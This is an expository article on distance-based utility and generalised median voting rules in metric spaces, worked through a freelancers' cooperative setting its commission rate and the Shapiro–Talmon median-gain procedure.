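# Distance-based utility and generalised median rules for collective choice in metric spaces

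## Ideal points, distances and the decisions they describe

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. One branch treats the possible decisions as points in a space, with a distance between every two, and assumes that members like an outcome less the further it lies from the one they would choose if they decided alone. A voting rule then has to pick one point when members name different ones. The points can be numbers, such as tax rates, or budgets, committees, rankings or drafts of a law, so a group can use the same rule for very different decisions.

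A cooperative of five freelancers takes a 20% commission on every job it finds for its members. The members would prefer 10%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 25%. Three of them want a cut and two want a rise, but a vote between "lower" and "higher" would not set the rate, and the three who want a cut disagree about its size. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) uses this case, which is small enough to check by hand, to illustrate a procedure by which online communities could govern themselves.

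### The parts of the model

A **metric space** is a set X of possible outcomes together with a distance d(x, y) between any two of them. The distance must be the same in both directions, zero between an outcome and itself, and positive between different outcomes. It must also obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. For commission rates, the obvious distance is the difference in percentage points.

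A member's **ideal point** is the outcome the member likes best. It is usually written vᵢ for member i, or q when only one member matters. The member prefers x to y exactly when d(vᵢ, x) < d(vᵢ, y), and is indifferent when the two distances are equal. For example, the member at 18% prefers the current 20% to a rate of 15%, and is indifferent between 16% and 20%. The list of everyone's ideal points, V = (v₁, …, vₙ), is the **profile** of votes.

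Each member therefore only has to name one point, and the metric gives a complete ranking of all the others, even when there are infinitely many. The triangle inequality also limits disagreement. If two ideal points lie a distance c apart, no outcome can be more than c further from one than from the other. Using a metric thus assumes that two members who want almost the same thing feel almost the same about everything else, which is a substantial assumption about people.

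The **status quo**, s, is the current outcome, which stays in force unless a proposal replaces it. Here s = 20%. Shapiro and Talmon place it in the same space as the proposals so that members can measure their distance from it. The status quo need not be a policy that anyone chose. It is an empty chair when a group elects its first chair, or a blank page when the group drafts its first bylaws.

**Pairwise majority** compares two outcomes by counting the members who are closer to each. If the choice is between 18% and 20%, the members at 10%, 15% and 18% favour 18% and the other two favour 20%, so 18% wins by three to two. A **Condorcet winner**, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an outcome that beats every other outcome by pairwise majority. In the cooperative, 18% is the Condorcet winner, because the members at 10%, 15% and 18% prefer it to any higher rate and the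 members at 18%, 22% and 25% prefer it to any lower one. No profile can have two Condorcet winners, since each would have to beat the other. Many profiles have none, because when the outcomes don't all lie on a single line, a majority can easily prefer a to b, another majority b to c, and a third c to a.

### Six spaces

These definitions don't require the outcomes to be numbers. *Aggregation over Metric Spaces* (Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues, 2021) works through six kinds of decision, each with its own set of points and distance, and Shapiro and Talmon adopt all six.

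| Decision | Points of the space | Distance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing one officer | Candidates | 1 between any two different candidates (the discrete metric) | Alice to Bob: 1 |
| Setting a rate | Numbers on a line | Absolute difference | 20% to 18%: 2 percentage points |
| Dividing a budget | Lists of shares that add up to 1 (the simplex) | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3): √0.02 ≈ 0.14 |
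| Choosing a committee | Sets of people | Number of people who are in one set but not the other (the symmetric difference) | {A, B, C} to {A, C, D}: 2 |
| Ranking priorities | Orderings of a list | Fewest swaps of neighbouring items | growth, welfare, quality to quality, growth, welfare: 2 |
| Drafting a text | Sequences of clauses | Cheapest series of edits | Replacing one clause: 2 (a deletion and an insertion) |

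When the options are candidates, the metric adds nothing to an ordinary first-choice ballot, because a member who wants Alice is equally far from Bob and Carol and so indifferent between them. Suppose two members out of five want Alice and the other three each want a different rival. Alice beats each rival by two votes to one, because the other two members are indifferent. She is therefore the Condorcet winner on the definition that Bulteau and colleagues use, although only two fifths of the group want her. Some authors define majority rule more strictly. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, a handbook chapter, requires more than half of all members to prefer the winner, and by that standard Alice does not beat any of her rivals.

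A budget with three categories is a point in a triangle, and a budget with two is a point on a line, so rate-setting is the simplest case of budgeting. The straight-line distance is a choice, as Bulteau and colleagues acknowledge, and other distances on the simplex would also work. Moving a tenth of the budget from marketing to infrastructure is a straight-line distance of about 0.141. Taking the same tenth from marketing and dividing it equally between infrastructure and member benefits is a distance of about 0.122. Both changes move the same amount of money, but the straight-line distance is shorter when the change is spread over more categories. If the group added up the absolute changes instead, the two distances would be equal.

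For committees, each person is a separate yes-or-no question, and each disagreement adds 1 to the distance. On a board of fixed size, replacing any one person adds 2. For rankings, the number of swaps equals the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. In the table's example, quality has moved ahead of both growth and welfare, which reverses two pairs. With three items, the distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 3 for exact reverses.

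For texts, the standard edit distance (Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Bulteau and colleagues use a variant that allows insertions, deletions and swaps of neighbours but no substitutions, which is why replacing a clause counts as two edits in the table. Their units are whole sentences rather than letters. They want the content of a constitution to matter more than its order, so an insertion or deletion adds 1 to the distance, while a swap of two neighbouring sentences adds only 1/ℓ², where ℓ is the length of the longest draft that any voter submits. Completely reversing a draft of ℓ sentences takes ℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 swaps, which together add less than 1/2, so any reordering is a smaller change than one new sentence. A side effect is that the distance depends on the votes, because one very long draft makes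 reordering count for less in everybody's distances.

The spaces also differ in the compromises they allow. Any two rates or budgets have a point exactly halfway between them, but no option lies between Alice and Bob. The committees {A} and {B} have two halfway points, {A, B} and the empty committee, each at distance 1 from both, and the metric gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### From Black's committees to general metric spaces

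The model began on a single line. Suzuki and Vetta (2020), in *How Many Freemasons Are There?*, trace it to the economist Harold Hotelling, who studied two sellers competing for customers spread along a line and saw that two political parties would have a similar reason to move towards each other. The economist Duncan Black applied the geometry to committees in 1948. He wanted to know which motion, if any, could defeat every other by a simple majority, and complained in his original article that "there is no part of economic theory which applies" (quoted in Vlek's 2009 lecture slides, *Duncan Black*).

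Black's answer requires a condition called **single-peakedness**. When the possible motions are ordered along a line, a member's preferences are single-peaked if they rise steadily up to the ideal point and fall steadily after it, so that of two motions on the same side of the ideal point the member always prefers the nearer. Black expected this pattern for numerical questions, such as the age at which children may leave school. If every member's preferences are single-peaked and the number of members is odd, the median ideal point is the Condorcet winner. The proof is the same as the one given for the 18% commission. With an even number of members, there may be no Condorcet winner. If the member at 25% leaves the cooperative, every rate from 15% to 18% is unbeaten, but none beats all the others.

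Preference by closeness is a stronger condition than single-peakedness, which leaves open how a member compares two motions on opposite sides of the ideal point. A freelancer who would like 18% but dreads expensive commissions could prefer 12% to 20% and still have single-peaked preferences. Closeness rules this out because 12% is six points from the ideal and 20% is only two. Miller points out that two voters with the same ideal point can disagree about other alternatives under single-peakedness, but never under closeness.

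Under the stronger condition, a majority of an odd number of voters on a line always makes the same choice as the median member, so x beats y if and only if x is closer to the median ideal point. For example, in a contest between 15% and 22%, the median member's ideal point of 18% is three points from 15% and four from 22%, and the group votes three to two for 15%. Black's weaker condition would not have settled that contest from the ideal points alone.

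Suzuki and Vetta say that Anthony Downs formally developed the spatial model of voting in 1957, in a theory of competing parties, while Miller traces its formal origin to Black's work and says people usually associate it with Downs. Later researchers added dimensions, because political questions seldom vary in only one respect, and found that there may then be no Condorcet winner even when everybody votes for the closest option. Others replaced Euclidean space with more abstract geometries, though most of these still resembled continuous space.

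Bulteau and colleagues dropped that restriction. Their framework allows any metric space, including finite ones such as the set of all rankings, so the same definitions cover both an election and a constitution. Black took the motions as given, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*. Bulteau and colleagues instead treat every ideal point as both a vote and a proposal, so the members are equal as proposers as well as voters.

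Their reason is that a majority may want to leave the status quo and yet find no option on the ballot that a majority prefers to it. The status quo then survives, perhaps only because whoever drew up the ballot lacked the skill or the wish to include a better option. If members supply the options themselves, nobody holds that power over the ballot. But this equality does not guarantee that anyone will propose a good compromise, since each member proposes only their own ideal point.

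### Three meanings of "generalised median"

Several rules in this field extend the median beyond Black's case, and three different ideas share the name "generalised median".

- In voting theory, *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) uses the name for rules that Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterised, which take the median of the real votes together with **phantom votes**, fixed extra votes that nobody casts.
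- In pattern recognition, the generalised median of a collection of objects is the point of the whole space with the least total distance to them, whether or not it belongs to the collection.
- Shapiro and Talmon give the name to a score for proposals: the k-th largest gain among the members, where k is the number of members who must gain before a proposal can pass and a member's gain is the distance by which the proposal comes closer to the ideal point than the status quo does.

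The three are easy to confuse in the cooperative because they can all lead to 18%. With no phantoms, 18% is the median of the five votes. It also has the smallest total distance to them, 22 percentage points against 24 for the current rate. With k = 3, it has the highest third-largest gain, 2 points. Two phantom votes at 20% would be enough to break this agreement, since the median of the enlarged list would be 20% and the commission would not change.

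The three ideas correspond to three views of how a group should choose. One is that the group should adopt the proposal that gives its median member the largest gain over the status quo. Another is that it should choose the outcome that minimises either the total distance to all the ideal points or the largest of those distances. For the cooperative, minimising the total gives 18% and minimising the largest distance gives 17.5%, halfway between the two extreme members. The third is that the group should take a median of the ideal points themselves, with or without phantom votes, and do so separately on each axis when the space has more than one.

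## Utility as distance gained over the status quo

To find the proposal that gives the median member the largest gain, a group has to calculate what each proposal is worth to each member. For a member with ideal point q, Shapiro and Talmon define the **gain** from a proposal p as

u(q, p) = d(q, s) − d(q, p).

A member's utility for a proposal p is positive if the member prefers p to the status quo s, negative if the member prefers s, and zero if the two are equally far from the member's ideal. In the cooperative, the member who wants a commission of 10% is ten points from the current 20%. A cut to 15% would reduce that distance to five points, so its utility to this member is 5.

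| Member's ideal rate | Gain from 15% | Gain from 18% | Gain from 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5 | +2 | −2 |
| 15% | +5 | +2 | −2 |
| 18% | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| 22% | −5 | −2 | +2 |
| 25% | −5 | −2 | +2 |

### Bounds on the gain

The status quo is worth zero to everyone, because the two distances in the formula are equal there. No member can gain more than d(q, s), since d(q, p) is never negative, and a member gains this much only at their ideal point. Members close to the status quo therefore have little to gain from any change, but they can lose a great deal.

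The triangle inequality also limits utility by the distance between the status quo and the proposal. Since d(q, s) ≤ d(q, p) + d(p, s), we have u(q, p) ≤ d(s, p). Swapping s and p shows that a loss cannot exceed d(s, p) either. A two-point change in the commission therefore raises or lowers any member's utility by at most two points, however extreme the member's ideal rate.

By the same reasoning, amending a proposal from p to p′ changes each member's gain by at most d(p, p′). A member who gains 2 from a cut to 18% therefore gains something from any rate less than two points away from 18%. Moving a member's ideal point can change their gain by up to twice the distance moved, because it alters both distances in the formula. If a member's ideal rate moves from 18% to 20%, their gain from an 18% commission falls from +2 to −2.

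The proposals that a member prefers to s fill a ball around the member's ideal point q, with s on its boundary. For the member at 18%, the ball contains every rate strictly between 16% and 20%. In a plane, it is the inside of the circle centred on q that passes through s. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020), a study of how coalitions form around proposals, uses the perpendicular bisector of the segment from p to s to identify which members prefer a given proposal p. Members on p's side of this line prefer p to s.

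In spaces with few points, the ball can be very small. A member whose ideal ranking is one swap away from the current one prefers only that ideal to the status quo, since every other ranking is at least as far from the ideal as the current one is. The formula can also give odd results for committees. If the status quo is an empty board, a member's gain from a proposed board is the number of people on it the member wants minus the number the member doesn't want. A member who wanted three people and gets only one of them on a board of three has a gain of 1 − 2 = −1, which implies that the member would rather have no board at all, though few real members would feel that way.

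In Elkind and colleagues' model, distance determines only whether a member finds a proposal acceptable, and they do not expect members to compare acceptable proposals by distance. *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (2022), a later paper on the same process, assumes that voters prefer closer proposals but still lets a voter support any proposal closer than the status quo. The gain uses more information from the metric than either model because it measures the size of each improvement.

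### Why measure from the status quo?

Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that standard social choice theory is mistaken in giving the status quo no special place. When a group votes on a single proposal, anyone who prefers the status quo can vote no. If the ballot offers several proposals and leaves out the status quo, voters lose that option, and whoever drew up the ballot has in effect vetoed the status quo for them. Shapiro and Talmon quote Clark Kerr's remark that "the status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed", and object that a closed list of proposals makes such a veto possible.

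Their clearest example comes from Richelson (1984), in *Social choice and the status quo*. Nine voters rank three proposals, a, b and c, together with the status quo s:

- Three voters rank them a, s, b, c.
- Four voters rank them c, s, a, b.
- Two voters rank them b, s, c, a.

If each voter names a favourite, c wins with four of the nine votes. But five voters prefer the status quo s to c, and s also beats a by six votes to three and b by seven to two. It is therefore the Condorcet winner even though nobody ranks it first, and a ballot without s would not show this.

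Shapiro and Talmon also appeal to Kenneth Arrow and James Buchanan. Arrow wrote that, at least in legislation, the status quo has "a built-in edge over all alternative proposals". Buchanan wrote in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter available on Econlib, that the choice is always "between what is and what might be". Arrow's remark describes how legislatures behave but gives no reason for a voting rule to favour the existing law. Buchanan explicitly denied that starting from the status quo amounts to defending it, and thought that almost everyone would privately prefer some other arrangement.

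These arguments are good reasons to keep the status quo on the ballot, but they do not show that a group should measure every proposal from it. A group could include s as one option among many and never calculate a gain. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* gives another argument that comes closer to justifying this measure. People know the present state from experience and have to imagine all the others, so they should find it easier to compare a proposal with the present than with another proposal. If voters misjudge a comparison between two imagined states with probability e, the chance of getting z such comparisons right is (1 − e)ᶻ, which shrinks quickly as z grows. This argument applies only to voters who judge proposals for themselves. When a member names only an ideal point, the group uses the metric to make all the comparisons, and comparing two proposals is no harder than comparing one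 with the status quo.

Measuring from the status quo also has a drawback, because the group's choice can then depend on where it started. Richelson used the status quo as a benchmark so that a majority would not end up worse off, but found that repeated use of one such procedure gave results "heavily influenced by the starting point". When utility is the gain over the status quo, a different status quo changes which proposals a member supports and how much each is worth to them, so two groups with identical ideal points can choose differently if they inherited a different status quo.

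### The cost of moving

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* contains a forerunner of the gain called **transition utility**. Each voter has a utility U(x) for every state x, and moving from the current state s to another state s′ costs d(s, s′). The value of the move is

T(s, s′) = U(s′) − U(s) − d(s, s′).

A voter wants to move only if the improvement is larger than the cost. The distance need not be a full metric. It can be larger in one direction than in the other, as when building something costs more than demolishing it, and it can be zero between different states.

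Under transition utility, a voter's ranking can change with the status quo. Suppose a town is choosing a new site for its hospital, and a voter values site A at 10 and site B at 12. If moving from the present site costs 1 for A and 5 for B, the voter prefers A, by 9 to 7. If the hospital starts out near B and the costs are reversed, the voter prefers B, by 11 to 5. With the distance-based gain, by contrast, changing the status quo s changes which proposals have a positive gain but not how a voter ranks them.

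It might seem natural to combine the two ideas by letting U(x) be minus the distance from x to the ideal point, and using the same metric for the cost of moving. The result is

T(s, p) = d(q, s) − d(q, p) − d(s, p) = u(q, p) − d(s, p).

This value can never be positive, because a gain never exceeds the distance between s and p. Keeping the status quo has a value of zero, so no member would ever strictly prefer a change. The member at 10% gains 5 from a cut to 15%, but subtracting the distance of 5 between the status quo and the proposal leaves zero. The same is true of any proposal on a shortest path from s to the member's ideal point, and every other proposal has a negative value.

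The 2026 utility avoids the problem by not subtracting the distance between the proposal and the status quo. A less drastic solution would be to subtract a fraction of that distance. If half were subtracted, the member at 18% would support rates between about 17.3% and 20%, instead of between 16% and 20%. When none is subtracted, a group can replace its bylaws for a tiny gain, even if everyone then has to learn new ones. Members who care about such disruption can express that concern only by naming an ideal point closer to the status quo.

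### Comparing gains between members

Since d(q, s) is the same for every proposal, a member's gain, d(q, s) − d(q, p), ranks proposals from closest to farthest. The members' total gain is their total distance to s minus their total distance to p, so the proposal with the largest total gain has the smallest total distance.

Measuring utility as gain over the status quo matters when a rule compares one member's utility with another's. Suppose the cooperative chose the rate with the smallest median distance to the five ideal points, without comparing those distances with the ones at the current 20%. Two rates would tie, 18.5% and 21.5%, each with a median distance of 3.5 points. But raising the rate to 21.5% would leave three of the five members 1.5 points worse off than they are now. The median gain is +1.5 points for 18.5% and −1.5 for 21.5%. Similarly, minimising the largest distance gives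 17.5%, while maximising the smallest gain keeps the commission at 20%, because every change makes somebody worse off.

Comparing gains assumes that one unit of distance is worth the same to every member, which nobody in the cooperative has said. When the commission falls by two points, a freelancer who bills €100,000 a year through the cooperative saves €2,000, and one who bills €5,000 saves €100. If both want a rate of 18% or less, the formula still gives each a gain of 2.

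Economists have long argued about whether comparisons of utility between people mean anything. Arrow's framework rules them out, since it uses only each person's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison. A level comparison says that one person is at least as well off as another. A unit comparison gives the ratio between two people's gains or losses. A theory can allow unit comparisons without level comparisons by treating two sets of utilities as equivalent if they differ only by a common multiplier a and a separate constant bᵢ for each person: Wᵢ* = aWᵢ + bᵢ.

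Comparing gains across members requires only unit comparisons, because the constant bᵢ appears in the utility of both the proposal and the status quo and so cancels, and the multiplier scales everyone's gain equally. The median distance requires level comparisons, since it treats two members at the same distance from an outcome as equally well off. Counting the members who prefer p to s requires no comparison between people. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, similarly measures each driver's surplus as a reference cost minus the actual cost. The comparisons that a designer accepts then determine the form of the welfare function.

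Requiring the same multiplier for every member is a real restriction, even on a line. If any rate is available and gains are unweighted, the median gain is highest at 18%, where the three members who want a cut each gain 2. Suppose the member at 18% cares ten times as much about each point as the others do, and the group multiplies that member's gains by ten. The highest median gain is then about 3.6, at a rate of about 16.4%, where that member's weighted gain equals the gain of each of the other two. Perversely, the rate has moved away from the member who cares most, so the median gain does not respond to intensity in the way that a total would.

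*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes a test of whether the members' rankings alone can justify a common unit of utility. Utilities are comparable if there is a family of moves through the space of outcomes such that a move of size t raises everyone's utility by exactly t. An extra t units of money would do this if each person's utility were money plus some function of everything else. Distance gains fail the test whenever an outcome lies on a shortest path between two members' ideal points, because the triangle inequality then rules out any move that brings the outcome closer to both points. The comparison between members therefore depends on the group's decision to accept the metric as a common measure, which may be reasonable but is an ethical and political decision.

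### Plain and squared distance

Choosing a metric also does not determine how loss grows with distance. Many voting models use squared Euclidean distance, so each equal step away from the ideal point adds more loss than the one before. Squaring preserves the order of distances, so each member still ranks the outcomes, including the status quo, in the same order. But it can change which proposal has the largest median gain across members.

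To see how, write the proposal as p = s + rθ, where θ is a direction of length 1 and r is the distance moved. Expanding the squares gives

‖q − s‖² − ‖q − p‖² = 2r⟨q − s, θ⟩ − r².

The inner product ⟨q − s, θ⟩ is the distance from s to the member's ideal point measured along the direction θ. The squared gain is positive exactly when this distance exceeds r/2, which is the same halfway test as before.

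When the number of members is odd and m is the median of these distances along θ, the median squared gain is 2rm − r², because the other terms are the same for everyone. If m is positive, the best move in that direction is r = m, which gives a median squared gain of m². The best proposal overall therefore lies in the direction where m is largest. A median hyperplane is a flat surface, or a line when the space is a plane, with no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side. The best proposal is the foot of the perpendicular from s to the farthest median hyperplane. When the outcomes lie on a line, the only median hyperplane is the median ideal point, so the cooperative would choose 18% on either scale.

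In a plane, the two scales can disagree. Suppose three members have ideal points at the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and the status quo lies on the side AB, 0.375 from A. It is then 0.625 from B and 0.875 from C. On both scales, the best proposal lies on BC. It helps the members at B and C and harms the member at A.

With plain distance, a point on BC at distance t from B gives the member at B a gain of 0.625 − t and the member at C a gain of 0.875 − (1 − t) = t − 0.125. The smaller gain is largest when the two are equal, at t = 0.375, where both members gain 0.25. With squared distance, the farthest median line is BC itself, and the perpendicular from s meets it at t = 0.3125, where both members gain about 0.293 in squared distance. In plain distance, the member at B would gain 0.3125 at this second point and the member at C only 0.1875.

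The squared gain equals the plain gain multiplied by d(q, s) + d(q, p), so squaring gives more weight to members who are far from both outcomes. The member at C starts farther away than the member at B, so each step towards C counts for more, and the proposal does not have to move as far along BC to equalise the two gains.

Squaring distances has a serious drawback for a group that compares gains. With plain distance, a member's gain from a change cannot exceed the size of the change, but squaring removes this limit. If a commission is cut from 20% to 18%, a member who wants 10% gets a squared gain of 100 − 64 = 36, while a member who wants no commission gets 400 − 324 = 76, though both gain 2 on the plain scale. Any rule that adds up squared gains therefore gives extreme members more influence and rewards exaggeration.

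Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, give a different reason to prefer plain distance. Researchers who estimate legislators' positions from their votes usually assume utilities based on squared distance, or on a bell-shaped function of it, and neither obeys the triangle inequality. The squared distance from 10 to 20 is 100, but going by way of 15 gives only 25 + 25 = 50. Lee and colleagues argue that such distances are a poor basis for measuring a party's unity or finding its factions. In a simulated legislature with two factions in each party, two standard methods largely merged each party's factions. Their model, which uses plain distance, separated the factions better, but its predictions of votes in the US House were only competitive with those of one standard method.

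This supports plain distance as a description of where legislators stand in relation to one another, but it is weak evidence of how much they gain or lose from a law. If members always vote for the closer outcome, plain and squared distance predict the same votes, so even a perfect voting record could not show which scale is right. Caradonna and Raines show that two utilities for the same preference have no common unit if one is a nonlinear transformation of the other. A group that wants to compare its members' gains must therefore use the same scale for everyone, and it cannot determine which scale to use from their rankings.

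## Choosing by the median member's gain

Shapiro and Talmon propose a rule for turning members' gains from each proposal into a group decision. If k members must gain before a proposal can pass, the proposal's score is the k-th largest gain among the members. The group adopts the proposal with the highest score, provided that score is positive. With five members and a bare majority, k is 3 and the score is the median gain.

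### From sealed votes to a decision

The group's constitution sets a required share σ for each kind of decision. The share is at least one half and less than one, and k is σn rounded up. In the cooperative, ordinary decisions have σ = 1/2, so k = 3, and changes to the constitution have σ = 2/3, so k = 4. A complete decision, which Shapiro and Talmon call an epoch, goes as follows:

1. Every member submits an ideal point in a sealed vote. The group opens all the votes together, and nobody can change a vote until the epoch ends.
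2. Each ideal point becomes a proposal, and the group calculates every member's gain from it.
3. A proposal stays in contention only if at least k members strictly gain from it. Shapiro and Talmon call such a proposal supported.
4. The supported proposal with the highest score leads, as long as its score is positive. The constitution says how to break ties.
5. Members may then submit further proposals from any source, including negotiation, an algorithm or an AI mediator. The group scores these alongside the ideal points and finds the leader again.
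6. The epoch ends when the same proposal has led for two rounds in a row, or when two rounds in a row have produced no supported proposal. The group adopts the leader if there is one and otherwise keeps the status quo.

Each member can have only one further proposal at a time and must gain from it. At least k members must gain from the proposal, and it must score higher than the previous round's leader, or above zero if there was no leader. It must also lie at least a fixed distance ε from every vote and from every further proposal already made in the epoch.

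The minimum distance ensures that the epoch ends. Members can propose only outcomes that are closer to their ideal than the status quo is, so all proposals fall within a bounded region. In the cooperative, that region runs from 0% to 30%, and if ε is one percentage point, it can hold at most 23 rates besides the five votes. Shapiro and Talmon prove that the epoch ends in any space where a finite number of small balls can cover each bounded region, which is true of all six spaces described earlier.

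The stopping rule can also end an epoch too soon. If no ideal point has enough support and nobody finds a supported compromise in the next round, the status quo stays in force, even if a third round would have uncovered a good compromise.

The support test in step 3 is redundant for this score, because the k-th largest gain is positive exactly when at least k members strictly gain from the proposal. The test matters for other scores, such as the average gain. If two members each gained 10 points and three each lost 1, the average would be positive although most members would be worse off, and only the support test would stop the proposal.

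The threshold k determines both whether a proposal can pass and which member's gain is used to rank it against the others. A higher k makes change harder and makes the ranking depend on members who gain less. In a group of five, a proposal's score is the second-smallest gain when k = 4 and the smallest when k = 5.

### Where a high score is possible

A member with ideal point q gains at least t from a proposal p exactly when d(q, p) ≤ d(q, s) − t, that is, when p lies in the ball with centre q and radius d(q, s) − t. If that radius is negative, no proposal gives this member a gain of at least t. A score of t is therefore possible exactly when the balls of some k members share a point.

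At t = 0, every ball has the status quo on its boundary. As t rises, all the radii shrink by the same amount, and the highest possible score is the largest t at which k balls share a point. In the cooperative, the balls are intervals. At t = 1, they run from 1% to 19%, 11% to 19%, 17% to 19%, 21% to 23% and 21% to 29%, and the first three overlap between 17% and 19%. At t = 2, the third interval has shrunk to the single rate of 18%, which still belongs to the first two. For larger t, no three intervals share a point, so the highest possible score with k = 3 is 2 percentage points, at 18%.

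When k = 2 and the space is a line or a plane, two balls share a point as long as their radii add up to at least the distance between their centres. Two members with ideal points a and b can therefore both gain as much as

t = ½[d(a, s) + d(b, s) − d(a, b)].

This is half the extra distance of going from a to b through the status quo instead of directly. In the earlier example of a triangle ABC with the status quo on side AB, the formula gives 0 for the pair of members at A and B, 0.125 for the pair at A and C, and 0.25 for the pair at B and C. The best proposal therefore lies on BC.

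For larger k, the dimension of the space matters. If every two of several intervals on a line overlap, they all share a point, but discs in a plane can overlap in pairs without all sharing one. Suppose three members have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and the status quo is at its centre, about 1.155 from each. Any two of them can gain about 0.155 each by moving the outcome to the midpoint between their ideal points, but no outcome benefits all three. A change can therefore pass with k = 2 but not with k = 3.

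A member who wants to overtake the current leader can use the same calculation. If the leader's score is t, a new proposal beats it exactly when the proposal lies strictly inside at least k of the balls with radius d(q, s) − t. The votes are open by then, so anyone can work out which proposals would beat the leader.

### The outcome on a line

When the outcomes are numbers, the group can read the result directly from the ordered votes v₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎. A cut is a proposal p below the status quo s. A member whose ideal point is p or lower gains s − p, and a member whose ideal point is s or higher loses the same amount. Between p and s, the gain falls steadily as the ideal point rises. The members with the lowest ideal points gain most from any cut, so the k-th largest gain belongs to the member whose ideal point is v₍ₖ₎. That member gains most when p = v₍ₖ₎, so this is the best cut, with a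 score of s − v₍ₖ₎. If v₍ₖ₎ is not below s, no cut can pass.

For increases, the k-th largest gain belongs to the member with the k-th highest ideal point, v₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎. The best increase is to that point, and an increase can pass only if that point is above s.

If k is more than half of n, v₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎ cannot be higher than v₍ₖ₎, so a cut and an increase cannot both be possible. The outcome is therefore the middle one of three numbers:

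v₍ₙ₋ₖ₊₁₎, s and v₍ₖ₎.

The table gives the score of each member's ideal rate in the cooperative for two thresholds and two starting points.

| Proposed rate | s = 20%, k = 3 | s = 20%, k = 4 | s = 30%, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −10 | −4 |
| 15% | −1 | −5 | +1 |
| 18% | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| 22% | −2 | −2 | +8 |
| 25% | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| **Outcome** | **18%** | **20%** | **22%** |

With k = 3, the third-lowest and third-highest ideal points are both 18%, so the cooperative adopts 18% whatever the current rate is. With k = 4, the fourth-highest ideal point is 15% and the fourth-lowest is 22%. The current rate of 20% lies between them, so the cooperative keeps it, just as it would with two phantom votes at 20%. If the current rate were 30%, which is above both points, the cooperative would cut it to 22%.

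The condition that k is more than half of n matters when the number of members is even. Suppose the member at 25% leaves, so that four remain, and the commission is 18%. If σ = 1/2, k is 2, so half the members are enough to make a change. The members at 10% and 15% each gain 3 points from a cut to 15%, which passes. In the next epoch, the members at 18% and 22% each gain 3 points from an increase to 18%, which also passes. The commission could alternate between the two rates forever. Shapiro and Talmon advise a community that wants a strict majority to set σ slightly above one half, which would make k = 3 here.

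On a line, a group can also reach the median ideal point without calculating any scores. *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a procedure in which each member chooses either to propose or to keep the right to vote. If only one member proposes, that proposal takes effect. If several do, the remaining members vote on two of the proposals, drawn at random. When the number of members is odd and everyone's ideal point is public knowledge, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member proposes. In the cooperative, this equilibrium would again give 18%.

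Groups with an even number of members can do worse. In Gersbach's example, the members' ideal points are −4, −3, 3 and 4. In one equilibrium, the two extreme members make the proposals, the vote is tied, and a coin toss decides. Shapiro and Talmon avoid any contest over who proposes by turning every vote into a proposal, but they need a system that collects everyone's ideal point.

### When the status quo survives

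On a line, the status quo survives whenever it lies between the k-th highest and k-th lowest ideal points. For the cooperative, this interval is the single rate of 18% when k = 3, 15% to 22% when k = 4, and 10% to 25% when k = 5.

Thresholds above a simple majority are common. Black (1987), in *The Decisions of a Committee Using a Special Majority*, observes that societies often require two thirds or three quarters of the votes to amend their rules, and that company law and some constitutions have similar requirements. The chapter, from *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (first published in 1958), also starts with single-peaked preferences.

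Research on constitutions has found the same interval. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* considers a legislature of seven members with ideal points numbered from 1 to 7. If a revision needs six votes, no provision between Point 2 and Point 6 can change, because at least two members would object to any move. The formula gives these endpoints for n = 7 and k = 6. If five votes are enough, it gives the narrower interval from Point 3 to Point 5.

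Political scientists who study the US Congress call such a range the gridlock interval. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster, a delaying tactic in the Senate, or overrides a presidential veto, rather than the one that gives the bill a simple majority. When 60 of 100 senators can end a filibuster, the formula puts the ends of the interval at the 41st and 60th senators, ignoring the president's veto.

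Krehbiel's theory gives a different result when the status quo lies outside the interval. In the version of the game in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the median legislator proposes a bill and the senator whose vote would end a filibuster decides whether to let it through. Suppose the cooperative worked this way, with a current commission of 30% and four votes needed for a change. The median member could propose 18%, and the member at 22% would accept because 18% is four points from that member's ideal and 30% is eight. Under the median-gain rule, the cooperative would adopt 22%, because the member whose support is just enough for a change gets their ideal commission. In Krehbiel's game, the proposer needs only that member's consent.

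### The case for the rule

Shapiro and Talmon wrote their paper in response to a request from the economist Francesco Caselli for "a decision rule that maximises the utility of the median worker", which he needed for a theory of digital cooperatives. Economists usually predict what an organisation will do by assuming that it maximises something, such as profit in the case of an ordinary firm. Shapiro and Talmon cite *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, for the claim that models of cooperatives need such an objective function, and the median gain provides one.

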